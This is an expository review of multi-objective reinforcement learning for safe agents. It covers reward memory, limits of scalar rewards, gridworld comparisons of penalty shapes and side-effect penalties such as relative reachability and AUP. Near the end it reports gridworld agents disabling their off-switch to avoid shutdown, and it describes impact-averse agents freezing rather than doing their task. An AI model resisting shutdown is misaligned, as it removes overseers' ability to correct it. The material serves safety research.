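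If later rewards count for less, the agent also needs to know how much time has passed, because the right decision depends on the time as well as the total reward so far. Vamplew and colleagues therefore add the current discount, γ<sup>*t*</sup>, to the state. They found no earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning that identified this need.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine the total and the clock in one number, the *stock*. After each step, the agent adds the latest reward and divides by the discount factor:

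$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Past violations therefore grow relative to future ones, which has the same effect as shrinking the future ones. The method also learns the whole distribution of future returns, because the mean isn't enough to calculate an expected square. The method requires that multiplying all returns by γ never reverses a preference. A squared penalty alone meets this condition, but performance minus a squared penalty does not. For example, a performance of 3 with a violation of 2 scores 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Halving both gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is better than doing nothing. Applying SEBA to discounted totals would therefore require keeping the separate clock. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method can optimise any expected utility if there is no discounting and episode length is limited.

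Exponential functions are a partial exception to the need for memory. Since e<sup>−(*p*+*x*)</sup> equals e<sup>−*p*</sup> × e<sup>−*x*</sup>, past rewards multiply the value of every option by the same factor and don't change their order. But this holds only when there is one objective and no discounting. ELA adds an exponential for each objective, and the factors from past rewards differ between them, so an agent that applies ELA to totals still needs to remember each objective's total so far.

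### What a single reward can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that for most multi-objective tasks, a designer cannot avoid all this by finding a cleverer reward for each step. The proof concerns a *scalar Markov reward*, a single number that depends only on the current state and action. A task is a ranking of all policies based on their expected returns *J*₁ to *J<sub>k</sub>* on *k* objectives. A reward expresses the task if it produces the same ranking with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor.

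Their theorem is that if any scalar Markov reward expresses the task, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

Only rankings that a weighted sum can reproduce are therefore possible. This excludes strict maximin, lexicographic orderings and thresholds, except in degenerate cases, such as a maximin rule where one objective is always the lowest. It also excludes squaring the average violation, unless the resulting ranking matches that of a weighted sum.

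A second theorem shows that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions identically, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No new reward can therefore make a single episode's return equal to a quadratic, logarithmic or exponential function of the old return, unless the old reward is trivial. A reward can still square each step's violation, because the squared violation depends only on the current state and action.

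How restrictive these results are depends on how a task is defined. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a scalar reward is enough for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one.

The results also assume a fixed set of states, so they don't rule out adding memory to the state. Skalse and Abate give a related exception, a tree-shaped environment. Only one route leads to each state, so the state already reveals the past, and the designer can attach any function of the total to the final step. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment and produces a reward that fails in other environments. Their objection largely doesn't apply to an agent that keeps its own running total.

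### Learning from an average over episodes

If the curve applies to the average over episodes, the agent has to know what happens in other episodes as well as remember the current one. Ding and colleagues studied this with *Space Traders*, a small task in which a spacecraft travels from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, the indirect route always succeeds, the direct route is faster but succeeds only 90% of the time, and teleporting is instant but succeeds only 85% of the time. The goal is to travel as fast as possible while completing at least 88% of trips.

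The best policy flies direct on the way out and indirect on the way back, which succeeds on 90% of trips and takes 14.5 time units on average. But once the agent has reached B, it takes the direct route back, because that route succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the threshold, and the agent has no record of the trips that failed before reaching B. Flying direct on both legs would succeed on only 81% of trips, which is below the threshold, so the agent learns to fly indirect on the way out, and the average time rises to 19.9. Ding and colleagues report in the study's 2024 preprint that the agent found the best policy in only one of 20 runs and settled on the slower one in 13.

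They then gave the agent −1 for a failed trip, so that the expected reward on the first leg reflected its risk. With a learning rate that shrank to zero during training, the agent found the best policy in all 20 runs. But this depended on the layout of the task. When they added a state between the choice of the direct route and the possible failure, the agent went back to the slower policy. Another algorithm did better with the reward unchanged. It tracked how often the agent reached each state and what the agent earned in episodes that missed that state. Ding and colleagues found that this algorithm also succeeded in all 20 runs with a shrinking learning rate.

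Another approach adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their values. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) do this in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* for concave functions of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. The algorithm estimates these frequencies, uses the slope of the function there as a temporary reward, improves the policy a little and repeats. For a squared average, the slope is twice the current average, so the penalty per violation is 10 when the robot averages five violations per shift and 2 when it averages one. The penalty is linear at each step, but its weight keeps changing, much like a multiplier. Lin and colleagues note that the best policy may have to be random, as in the example of one reckless shift in ten.

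### Applying the curve to value estimates

Many multi-objective agents learn a separate Q-value for each objective and apply the curve only when they choose an action. A Q-value is an average of future returns, so squaring it leaves out the past and the variation between outcomes. Suppose the robot has committed three violations and is considering an action that is equally likely to lead to 0 or 2 more. Its Q-value for violations is 1, which squares to 1. Adding the three past violations before squaring gives 4² = 16, but this still leaves out the variation. Averaging the squares of the two possible totals gives the correct expected penalty, (3² + 5²)/2 = 17.

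The missing variation can lead the agent to choose the wrong action even with perfect estimates. Suppose one action has an even chance of causing 0 or 10 violations, and another always causes 6. Squaring their averages gives penalties of 25 and 36, so the first action looks better, even though its expected squared penalty is 50. Vamplew and colleagues call this kind of problem *value function interference*.

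They demonstrated it with a utility function equal to twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. Their average, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of only 5, so the agent prefers another action that always returns (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. They ran 100 trials for each combination of learning rate and amount of exploration. With learning rates up to 0.7, the agent ended on the wrong action in all but one trial.

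Interference can happen even in a deterministic environment if the agent alternates between equally good actions. Under SEBA, a performance of 9 with a violation of 2 and a performance of 5 with no violation both score 5. An agent that chooses between them at random stores an average performance of 7 and an average violation of 1, which appears to score 6. It may then reject a better alternative that scores 5.5. When Vamplew and colleagues made the agent always break ties the same way in a similar test, the share of trials that ended on the wrong policy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Some failures remained, probably because the agent's preferred action kept changing while its estimates settled. Lowering one reward by 0.0001 to remove the tie solved the problem in nearly every trial.

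They suggest that agents learn the distribution of returns for each action, not only the mean. The agent in the first example could then calculate that both outcomes have a utility of 9.

### Noisy estimates and non-linear choices

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), by Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, first reported that errors in Q-values cause problems when an agent chooses actions by a non-linear rule. With a single reward or a weighted sum, an agent that overestimates an action's total value by 0.5 can wrongly choose that action only if it is at most 0.5 worse than the best one, so the loss is never larger than the error.

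A threshold removes this protection. Ding and colleagues give an example with two actions worth (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The agent receives the second number if the first is above a threshold, and the second number minus 100 otherwise. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example only works with a value such as 8.8.) The first action has a utility of 5 and the second −94. If the agent overestimates the 8.5 by 0.5, the second action appears to have a utility of 6, so the agent chooses it and receives 99 less than it would have from the first.

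A squared penalty has no such cliff, but it becomes more sensitive to estimation error as violations grow. Overestimating a violation of 1 by 0.5 raises the penalty by 1.25, while the same error on a violation of 10 raises it by 10.25.

Space Traders shows how much noise can matter in training. With the extra penalty for failed trips, the agent found the best policy in all 20 runs when its learning rate shrank to zero, but in only 10 when the rate stayed constant and the latest outcomes kept moving its estimates. With the original reward, all 20 runs settled on the slower policy even when the rate shrank, because removing noise can't supply missing information.

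Q-learning also tends to overestimate values. If it overestimates every action equally, a weighted sum still ranks them correctly, but a curved or thresholded rule may not. Vamplew and colleagues tested this on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure with ten Pareto optimal policies, adding the same amount to every estimate. The weighted sum produced no errors, the Tchebycheff rule produced some, and the thresholded rule produced many even with slight overestimation. In one case with a time threshold of −13, adding 2.5 to every value moved a policy with a true time of −14 from eighth place to first. When they added different amounts to different policies, the weighted sum also produced errors, but fewer than the thresholded rule.

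### The sign trap

SEBA also penalizes a harmless action if the agent overestimates its alignment score. For example, squaring turns an estimate of +1 into a penalty of 1. Even without estimation error, SEBA penalizes repairing harm if the designer gives positive rewards for it.

In a 2021 paper, Vamplew and Foale proposed an alignment reward that credits repair as well as penalizing harm. It is based on a potential, which measures how far the environment has moved from an acceptable state. The agent receives the change in potential at each step, such as −1 for dropping a bottle and +1 for picking it up. Unlike in reward shaping, the designer doesn't reset the final potential to zero, so any harm that remains at the end still counts. They list a simpler state space among the benefits, presumably because the environment's current condition already shows the total so far.

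The following illustration shows what happens when the designer adds a square:

| Calculation | Drop a bottle and leave it | Drop a bottle and pick it up |
|---|---|---|
| Add the changes | −1 | 0 |
| Square each change, then subtract both | −1 | −2 |
| Add the changes, then subtract the square | −1 | 0 |

If the changes are simply added up, a robot that picks a dropped bottle up off the floor cancels the harm of dropping it. Squaring each change before adding them means the robot scores better by leaving the bottle there. Squaring the total instead avoids this problem.

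Squaring Q-values recreates the trap if the agent has no memory. After the robot drops the bottle, picking it up has a future alignment value of +1 and leaving it has a value of 0. The squared penalties are 1 and 0, so the robot leaves it. If the robot first adds the −1 it has already received, the totals become 0 and −1, and it picks the bottle up.

SEBA's designers thought it performed poorly in their gridworlds because of rewards of this kind. In these environments, they also applied the function to Q-values and left past rewards out of the state, because including them had not improved results. They did not test a corrected reward, so the size of the effect is unknown. The reward design probably can't explain a poor score in the environment where dropped bottles break, since the agent cannot repair the damage there.

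Some obvious fixes create new problems. If the designer sets positive changes to zero, the robot has no reason to pick the bottle up. If the designer squares each change but keeps its sign, the robot can gain reward by doing damage in small steps and undoing it in one large step. It could drop two bottles one at a time for −1 each, pick both up at once for +4, and repeat the cycle, gaining 2 each time.

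Counting the bottles on the floor at every step avoids these problems, but the penalty then grows the longer a bottle stays there. A bottle that lies on the floor for 20 steps incurs a penalty of 20, while one dropped on the last step incurs a penalty of 1. If only the final condition of the floor matters, the designer can count the bottles once, at the end of the episode, and square that number.

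## Gridworld experiments comparing penalty shapes

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) compared SEBA, SFELLA, TLO-A and a plain sum in four small gridworlds. TLO-A learned near-perfect policies in all four, so the other functions could improve on it only by losing fewer points while learning. SFELLA lost fewer points while learning than TLO-A in three worlds but usually failed to learn the safe policy in the fourth. A plain sum with a larger penalty weight scored about as well as the curved functions, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of a penalty's size than about the effect of its shape.

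### The four worlds

The worlds come from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, which tested agents meant to do a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. That paper took the idea of a hidden performance measure from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017).

In the two Bottles worlds, the agent fetches bottles from one end of a five-tile corridor and delivers them to the other. It can carry two at once, and the episode ends when it has delivered two. If it is carrying two, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile between the ends. It can pick up a dropped bottle in Unbreakable Bottles but loses it in Breakable Bottles. Carrying one bottle at a time avoids this risk but takes two more crossings, or eight more steps.

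Sokoban is named after a puzzle game about pushing boxes. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest solution is to push it down into a corner, where it stays stuck. Pushing it left takes longer, but the agent can undo that move.

In Doors, the agent can reach the goal in six moves by going through doors and leaving them open, or in eight if it closes them behind it. A detour around the doors takes ten.

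| World | Performance reward | Alignment objective | Hidden penalty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Bottles worlds | −1 per step, +25 per bottle delivered | −1 while a bottle is on the floor | −50 per bottle on the floor |
| Sokoban | −1 per step, +50 at the goal | −1 while the box is out of place | −25 per wall touching the box |
| Doors | −1 per step, +50 at the goal | −1 while any door is open | −10 for leaving a door open |

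At each step, the agent receives the change in the alignment objective, not its level. The hidden measure adds the last column to the performance reward, so its penalty for a broken bottle is fifty times larger than the penalty in the agent's own alignment reward.

### Scores during and after learning

In Experiment 1, each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and Smith and colleagues then tested it for 100 episodes with learning switched off. They ran every condition 100 times and applied each function to the agent's Q-values. The table gives average scores per episode on the hidden measure, with the original rewards:

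| World | Stage | Plain sum | SEBA | SFELLA | TLO-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | Learning | 1.48 | 1.43 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| | Test | 27.42 | 25.90 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | Learning | 28.76 | 28.71 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| | Test | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Sokoban | Learning | −14.97 | −14.98 | −10.29 | 10.76 |
| | Test | −4.00 | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |
| Doors | Learning | −0.47 | −0.48 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
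| | Test | 25.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |

SFELLA's advantage over TLO-A is that it makes fewer errors while learning, which matters for an agent that has to learn in a real building, where every mistake has consequences. In Breakable Bottles, the difference was 4.73 points per episode, equivalent to about one broken bottle every eleven episodes, though some of the difference comes from wasted steps rather than breakages. In Doors and Unbreakable Bottles, the difference was less than a point.

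SFELLA performed poorly in Sokoban, averaging 4.36. A run scores 40 if it ends with the careful policy and −4 if it ends with the box in the corner, so 19 careful runs and 81 careless ones would produce that average. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may be especially important in this world to get alignment right before pursuing performance.

ELA beat TLO-A only in Breakable Bottles, where it scored 4.08 during learning. It scored −9.33 in Doors and 16.35 in Unbreakable Bottles. This is probably because performance totals here are around 40, where ELA is so flat that the agent has almost no incentive to finish sooner.

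SEBA did slightly worse than the plain sum, by at most 0.05 during learning. Its designers attributed this to positive alignment rewards, but Breakable Bottles has none, and the arithmetic of that world explains the result better.

By the rules above, carrying one bottle at a time earns 36 points of performance. An agent that carries both has a 27% chance of dropping one on the three middle tiles, and then needs nine more steps to fetch another. Its expected performance is about 41.6, and its expected alignment score is −0.27. The functions turn these numbers into very different choices:

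| Function | Gain from carrying both | Penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.6 | 0.27 | Both |
| SEBA | 5.6 | 0.07 | Both |
| SFELLA | 0.14 | 0.31 | One at a time |

The average score for carrying both is about 28 on the hidden measure, close to what the plain sum scored in the test. Squaring makes SEBA's small penalty even smaller. SFELLA's exponential hardly changes the penalty, and the SFELLA agent is careful here because its logarithm reduces a gain of 5.6 points to 0.14.

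### Rescaling the rewards

Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with either the performance or the alignment reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, which gave nine settings per world including the original rewards. They predicted that TLO-A would do badly when the alignment reward changed scale, because its threshold would then be in the wrong place, and that continuous functions would do better.

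The results did not support this prediction. Across 16 combinations of world and changed alignment scale, the published table shows that SFELLA did significantly better than TLO-A during learning in six and significantly worse in two, though the text gives five and two. But SEBA and the plain sum each did better than TLO-A in seven and worse in one, so SFELLA's curve gave it no particular advantage. The paper's discussion describes this finding as contrary to the prediction, although its abstract and conclusion still present SFELLA as relatively robust to rescaling.

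TLO-A failed when the alignment reward became too small. With a factor of 0.1, its test score fell to 25 in Doors and −4 in Sokoban, matching the plain sum. SFELLA still scored 43 in Doors but failed in Sokoban. When the alignment reward grew by a factor of 10 or 100, TLO-A kept its perfect test scores in every world except Unbreakable Bottles, where its score fell to 37.80 at a factor of 100. Smith and colleagues think a threshold may limit the damage from very large rewards, because the agent ignores any improvement beyond it.

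Scaling up the performance reward hurts SFELLA much less than scaling up the alignment reward. Multiplying a large performance total by 100 adds about 4.6 to its logarithm, whatever the total was, so the ranking of policies hardly changes. In Breakable Bottles, this scaling lowered SFELLA's score during learning from 6.54 to 6.40. When the alignment reward was multiplied by 100 instead, the exponential magnified it further and the score fell to −3.49.

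The rescaled runs also allow a fairer comparison between the functions. TLO-A had a threshold tuned to these worlds, while the other functions used whatever scale the environment happened to provide. The next table compares TLO-A on the original rewards with the other functions on larger alignment rewards. The scores are averages during learning:

| World | Plain sum, alignment × 100 | SEBA, alignment × 10 | SFELLA, alignment × 10 | TLO-A, original |
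|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.05 | 6.32 | 4.44 | 1.81 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.42 | 27.62 | 25.90 | 27.09 |
| Sokoban | 10.86 | 10.88 | 10.92 | 10.76 |
| Doors | 3.95 | 3.43 | 3.74 | 3.87 |

In the tests after learning, all four columns show scores of 36 in Breakable Bottles, 40 in Sokoban, 43 in Doors and about 43.6 in Unbreakable Bottles. A plain sum with a penalty weight of 100 therefore finds the same policies as a well-tuned threshold, and loses slightly fewer points during learning. SEBA does as well with a factor of 10, which squaring turns into 100, even though some alignment rewards are still positive. The small penalty therefore probably lowered SEBA's scores more than the sign problem did.

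This comparison uses scales chosen with hindsight, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. For example, a plain sum with a factor of 10 still failed in Sokoban. But a designer who thinks a broken bottle is as bad as losing 50 points would be unlikely to choose a weight of 1. SFELLA's real achievement in Experiment 1 was finding the careful policy in Breakable Bottles and Doors despite a weight that was far too low.

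Small differences in the test scores for Breakable Bottles may not mean much. For a plain sum, dividing the alignment reward by 100 should have the same effect as multiplying the performance reward by 100. Yet these two settings scored 26.38 and 16.25.

### Decision paralysis

In some runs of Breakable Bottles, TLO-A's performance stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only at around episode 4,000. Smith and colleagues trace this to episodes in which the agent, while exploring, picks up a second bottle. It cannot put one down, and every step through the middle of the corridor risks a breakage. If that risk takes the expected alignment score below the threshold, TLO-A ranks staying put above every route to the destination.

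The agent loses a point for each step it waits, but under TLO-A no number of lost points makes crossing the better choice. Under SFELLA, the growing loss of performance eventually outweighs a fixed risk of breakage. Performance under TLO-A recovers as exploration declines, because the agent learns to take one bottle at a time and no longer gets into this position.

An agent that tries to minimise its impact may avoid pursuing its task at all, which is one of the problems that *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes for such agents. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis, and they expect a strict maximin agent with dozens of objectives to have the same problem.

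The proposed remedy is for the agent to ask a human overseer when the non-linear rule rejects an action that a plain sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan. If the two rules agree, the agent needn't ask, even if they agree on doing nothing. An agent standing at the source with two bottles would ask, because a plain sum would tell it to cross.

Smith and colleagues didn't test this remedy, which depends on the weights in the plain sum. If the penalty weight is very low, many reckless actions would score best under the plain sum, and the agent could ask about them constantly. If it is very high, inaction might score best under both rules, and the agent would stay stuck without asking. The overseer also needs to have a useful answer, which for the two bottles means either accepting the risk or coming to take one away.

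### Transforming rewards instead of Q-values

In an earlier workshop paper, Smith and colleagues tested applying each function to the rewards as they arrived instead of to the Q-values. With this change, SFELLA no longer beat TLO-A in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than TLO-A in Doors. The researchers had expected the change to affect only how quickly the agent learned, and suggested that the transformed rewards might have stopped it from exploring.

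A simpler explanation is that SFELLA turns a reward of −1 into −1.72, whether the −1 is for a step or a violation. In Doors, leaving the doors open saves two steps, or about 3.4 points, while the penalty for an open door is only 1.72. In Breakable Bottles, carrying both bottles saves eight steps, or nearly 14 points, far more than the expected penalty for a breakage.

When SFELLA is applied to the Q-value, by contrast, one extra step changes a performance total of around 40 by 1, and its logarithm by only about 0.02. A violation still subtracts up to 1.72, which makes it equivalent to about 70 steps, compared with one step in the other case. SFELLA's success in Experiment 1 depended on applying the logarithm to a large total.

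### Coarser steps

Experiment 2 asked whether SFELLA learns faster than TLO-A because it is continuous. Smith and colleagues rounded the value of one objective to the nearest multiple of a step size before applying SFELLA. If smoothness helps, larger steps should make learning worse. These are the average scores during learning:

| World | Alignment, step 0.01 | Alignment, step 1 | Alignment, step 100 | Performance, step 0.01 | Performance, step 1 | Performance, step 100 |
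|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.61 | 4.08 | 1.39 | 6.47 | 6.37 | −40.38 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.94 | 28.77 | 28.72 | 27.91 | 27.79 | −8.23 |
| Doors | 4.02 | 4.64 | −1.02 | 3.96 | 3.80 | −39.01 |

Coarser steps generally made SFELLA worse, as predicted. The largest steps round alignment scores to the nearest 100, which turns them all into zero because none in these worlds comes close to −50. The agent then ignores alignment and scores about the same as one using a plain sum with a very low penalty. This helps slightly in Unbreakable Bottles, because dropping a bottle does little harm there.

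Similarly, performance totals between −50 and 50 all round to zero. If delivering the bottles and wandering about have the same rounded value, the agent has no incentive to deliver them, which would explain scores near −40.

The steps of 1 are more informative. Rounding performance to whole numbers hardly mattered. Rounding alignment reduced the score in Breakable Bottles, where it turns an expected loss of 0.27 into zero, but slightly raised it in Doors. This is weak evidence that smoothness itself speeds up learning, and it fits equally well with the simpler idea that an agent needs to detect the differences that matter.

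TLO-A has one very large step, but its designers placed it where it was useful. Smith and colleagues did not tune the position of SFELLA's steps, and think moving them might restore some of its performance.

The Sokoban results are hard to interpret. SFELLA scored about −18 even with steps of 0.01, although the paper reports using a reward scale of 0.01 to help it. In Experiment 1, SFELLA scored 10.86 in the same world with performance multiplied by 0.01.

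### Food, drink and gold

Experiment 3 compares SFELLA with MORE in a task that never ends. The agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile with a gap between them, in a world that Matthias Rolf designed for MORE. Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile. The resources change as follows at each step:

| Tile | Food | Drink | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.1 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Drink | −0.018 | +0.02 | 0 |
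| Gap | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Gold | −0.018 | −0.09 | +0.1 to +1.6 |

These values come from the paper's method section. A passage in the discussion swaps the gains, giving 0.10 for drink and 0.02 for food, but the results confirm the method section's values. In the world without gold, MORE spent 56.3% of its time on drink, 10.6% on food and 33.1% on the gap. With the values above, it should gain 0.563 × 0.02 − 0.106 × 0.09 − 0.331 × 0.001, or about 0.0014 units of drink per step, which matches the reported figure.

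Under a plain sum, the food tile is worth 0.01 per step and the drink tile 0.002, so an agent that maximises the sum has an incentive to stay on the food tile while its drink runs down. In the experiment, the linear agent did settle on a single resource. To keep both resources from falling, an agent has to spend between about 4.5 and 5.6 steps on drink for each step on food, ignoring the small losses on the gap. MORE and SFELLA both averaged about 5.3.

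SFELLA and MORE otherwise behaved almost identically in this world. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps, SFELLA collected 0.98 units of food and MORE collected 0.55. The difference was statistically significant across 100 runs but amounted to only about four extra steps on the food tile.

Adding gold worth 0.1 per step changed little, and both agents spent about four of the last 5,000 steps collecting it. Smith and colleagues then doubled the value of gold repeatedly, with ten runs at each level. At a value of 1.6, SFELLA spent 258.4 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and MORE spent 40.0. SFELLA therefore collected about 413 units of gold, compared with 64 for MORE. (The paper gives 413.4 as SFELLA's lead, but this number is 258.4 × 1.6, its total. The lead is about 349.)

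The difference arises because MORE is almost flat once the agent has a few units of gold. As gold became more valuable, the MORE agent needed fewer visits to reach that level, so its visits peaked when gold was worth 0.2 to 0.4 and then declined. SFELLA's logarithm keeps rising, and the SFELLA agent's visits kept increasing, though only barely between 0.8 and 1.6. Smith and colleagues suspect that these visits would also decline if gold became valuable enough.

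SFELLA also spent fewer steps on the gap tile, 1,620 compared with about 1,855 for MORE. The suggested explanation is that MORE wastes time moving between the resources to keep them balanced at every moment, while SFELLA allows a temporary imbalance.

Whether SFELLA makes a good trade-off depends on what the resources represent. Smith and colleagues report that, at the highest gold value, SFELLA gained close to 100 units of gold per 1,000 steps while food and drink averaged about −2, which they describe as a small compromise. But if the agent needs food and drink to survive, a steady loss of both is a serious failure, and MORE's insensitivity to gold is safer. A designer with a hard requirement would also need a threshold or a constraint.

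### Evidence beyond these worlds

All of these worlds are small enough for the agent to learn with tables of features instead of a neural network. None has more than three objectives, although the main argument for soft maximin functions is that they can balance dozens. The code is public, but there seems to be no independent replication. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) studies a related gridworld, where each resource has a fixed target level and runs down while the agent collects another.

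The experiments also used memory inconsistently. The agent kept a running total of past rewards, decayed by 1% per step, in the food and drink worlds but not in the other four. The value function interference that Vamplew and colleagues later demonstrated could occur in the Bottles worlds, because carrying two bottles has random outcomes. SFELLA's perfect test score in Breakable Bottles suggests that the interference did no lasting harm there, but it could matter in a world with more varied outcomes.

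Memory also has a practical drawback. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose choices depend on past rewards has to keep receiving rewards after training, whereas an ordinary trained agent can act without them. If a person supplied the alignment scores during training, someone or something would have to keep supplying them for as long as the agent is in use.

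There is more evidence for ordered objectives in larger problems than for SFELLA or SEBA. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) combined thresholded Q-learning with neural networks for driving, and warns that its version suits only tasks that tolerate small local imperfections in the policy. Skalse and colleagues tested how well their lexicographic algorithms scale and compared them with other methods for enforcing safety constraints.

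The closest neural-network counterpart to these experiments is *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), which sets out to compare several ways of combining scores for different principles in language model training, including a weighted sum, the minimum and a soft minimum. Its weighted sum takes its starting weights from a statistical model of human preferences, which avoids the arbitrary weight of 1 used in the gridworlds. Its soft minimum has an adjustable temperature that sets how strongly the lowest score dominates. The soft minimum is close to MORE with a scaling factor, but the paper tests neither SFELLA's logarithm for gains nor SEBA's squared penalty.

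## Penalising one direction or deviation from a target

In the Bottles worlds, a bottle on the floor was bad and a clear floor was the best possible state. Many measures have no obvious best value, so the designer has to decide whether to penalise decreases, increases or both. Penalising only decreases leaves the agent free to make useful increases, but also dangerous ones, such as becoming harder to switch off. Penalising both directions discourages those dangerous increases along with some useful changes.

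### Counting only lost options

A designer can't list everything a robot might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues therefore penalised an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). At each step the agent receives the task reward minus a weight β times *d*, a measure of how far the current state *s* is from a *baseline* state *s′*. The baseline might be the starting state, or the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing.

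The *reachability* of state *y* from state *x* is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs under policy π. If γ<sub>*r*</sub> is 1, this is the probability of ever getting there. If it is lower, distant states count as less reachable. *Relative reachability* is the average loss across all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

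Taking the maximum with zero makes the penalty one-sided. A state that becomes easier to reach adds nothing to the penalty and can't offset another state that becomes harder to reach.

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Any irreversible change gave it the maximum value of 1, so breaking a hundred vases was penalised no more than breaking one. In a gridworld where the agent had to push a box aside, this measure failed to stop it from pushing the box into a corner, whatever the baseline. Relative reachability succeeded because a box in a corner leaves fewer states reachable than a box in the open.

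Relative reachability can still penalise each successive breakage less than the one before, whereas squaring penalises each one more. Suppose a room has *n* vases, each whole or broken, and a robot that can break any of them but repair none. All 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations are reachable at the start. Breaking one vase rules out half of them, and breaking a second rules out half of the rest. The first vase therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which could fix this. If all the weight went to the *n* states in which only one vase is whole, each breakage would add the same amount.

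### Counting gains in ability as well

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions *R<sub>i</sub>*, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. The penalty compares an action *a* with doing nothing, written ∅:

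$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

If an action raises one auxiliary value by 3 and lowers another by 2, the penalty before scaling is 5, or 2 if only decreases count. Dividing by the scaling term makes the penalty roughly independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards.

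These auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues used 30 functions that gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, and found that as few as five were enough. They attribute this to correlation between the values of different goals, since an agent that is stuck in a corner or switched off is worse at nearly everything.

Reaching the goal ends the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing equals the weight λ. With a task reward of 1, finishing gives a net reward of 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

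### The decrease-only test

Turner and colleagues changed one part of AUP at a time and ran each version in five gridworlds:

- In Options, the short route pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- In Damage, it runs into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, the agent is about to be shut down and can disable the off-switch.
- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and could then put it back.
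- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

A hidden performance measure subtracted 2 points for the side effect in each world. The standard agent learned by ordinary Q-learning, while the other versions below planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| Agent | Compared with | Changes penalised | Worlds failed |
|---|---|---|---|
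| AUP | Doing nothing from now on | Both directions | None |
| Decrease-only AUP | Doing nothing from now on | Losses | Correction |
| Inaction AUP | Never having acted | Both directions | Offset |
| Starting-state AUP | The starting state | Both directions | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | Never having acted | Losses | Correction, Offset |
| Standard | – | None | Options, Damage, Correction |

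Decrease-only AUP passed Options, Damage, Offset and Interference, so the direction of the penalty made no difference in four of the five worlds. It failed Correction because it does not penalise gains. Doing nothing in that world leads to shutdown, which puts every auxiliary goal out of reach, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain because it keeps them all within reach.

Penalising gains as well as losses isn't sufficient by itself. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error also failed Correction, even though it did this. It compared each action with doing nothing for a single step, and after one idle step the agent could still disable the switch. So for an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch was only 1. If the method had compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, the penalty would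 have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the direction of the penalty in a similar off-switch gridworld. They used a baseline in which the agent had never acted. Under both the relative reachability and attainable utility measures, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases, and left it alone when the penalty counted both decreases and increases. The pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

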